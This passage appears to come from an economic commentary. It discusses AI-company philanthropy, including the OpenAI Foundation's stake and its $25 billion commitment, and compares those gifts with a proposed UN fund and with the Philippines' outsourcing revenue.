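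Some AI money already goes to public purposes, but no foreign treasury has a claim on it. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of OpenAI in a 2025 restructuring and committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. Anthropic also spends heavily on matching donations. The people who control these gifts choose who receives them, so a government like that of the Philippines can't plan a budget around them, though a health charity in Kenya might well use the money better than a finance ministry would.

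The most concrete international request is for much less money. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, financed by voluntary contributions, to pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries. The Philippines alone collects about that much directly from outsourcing in 16 months.
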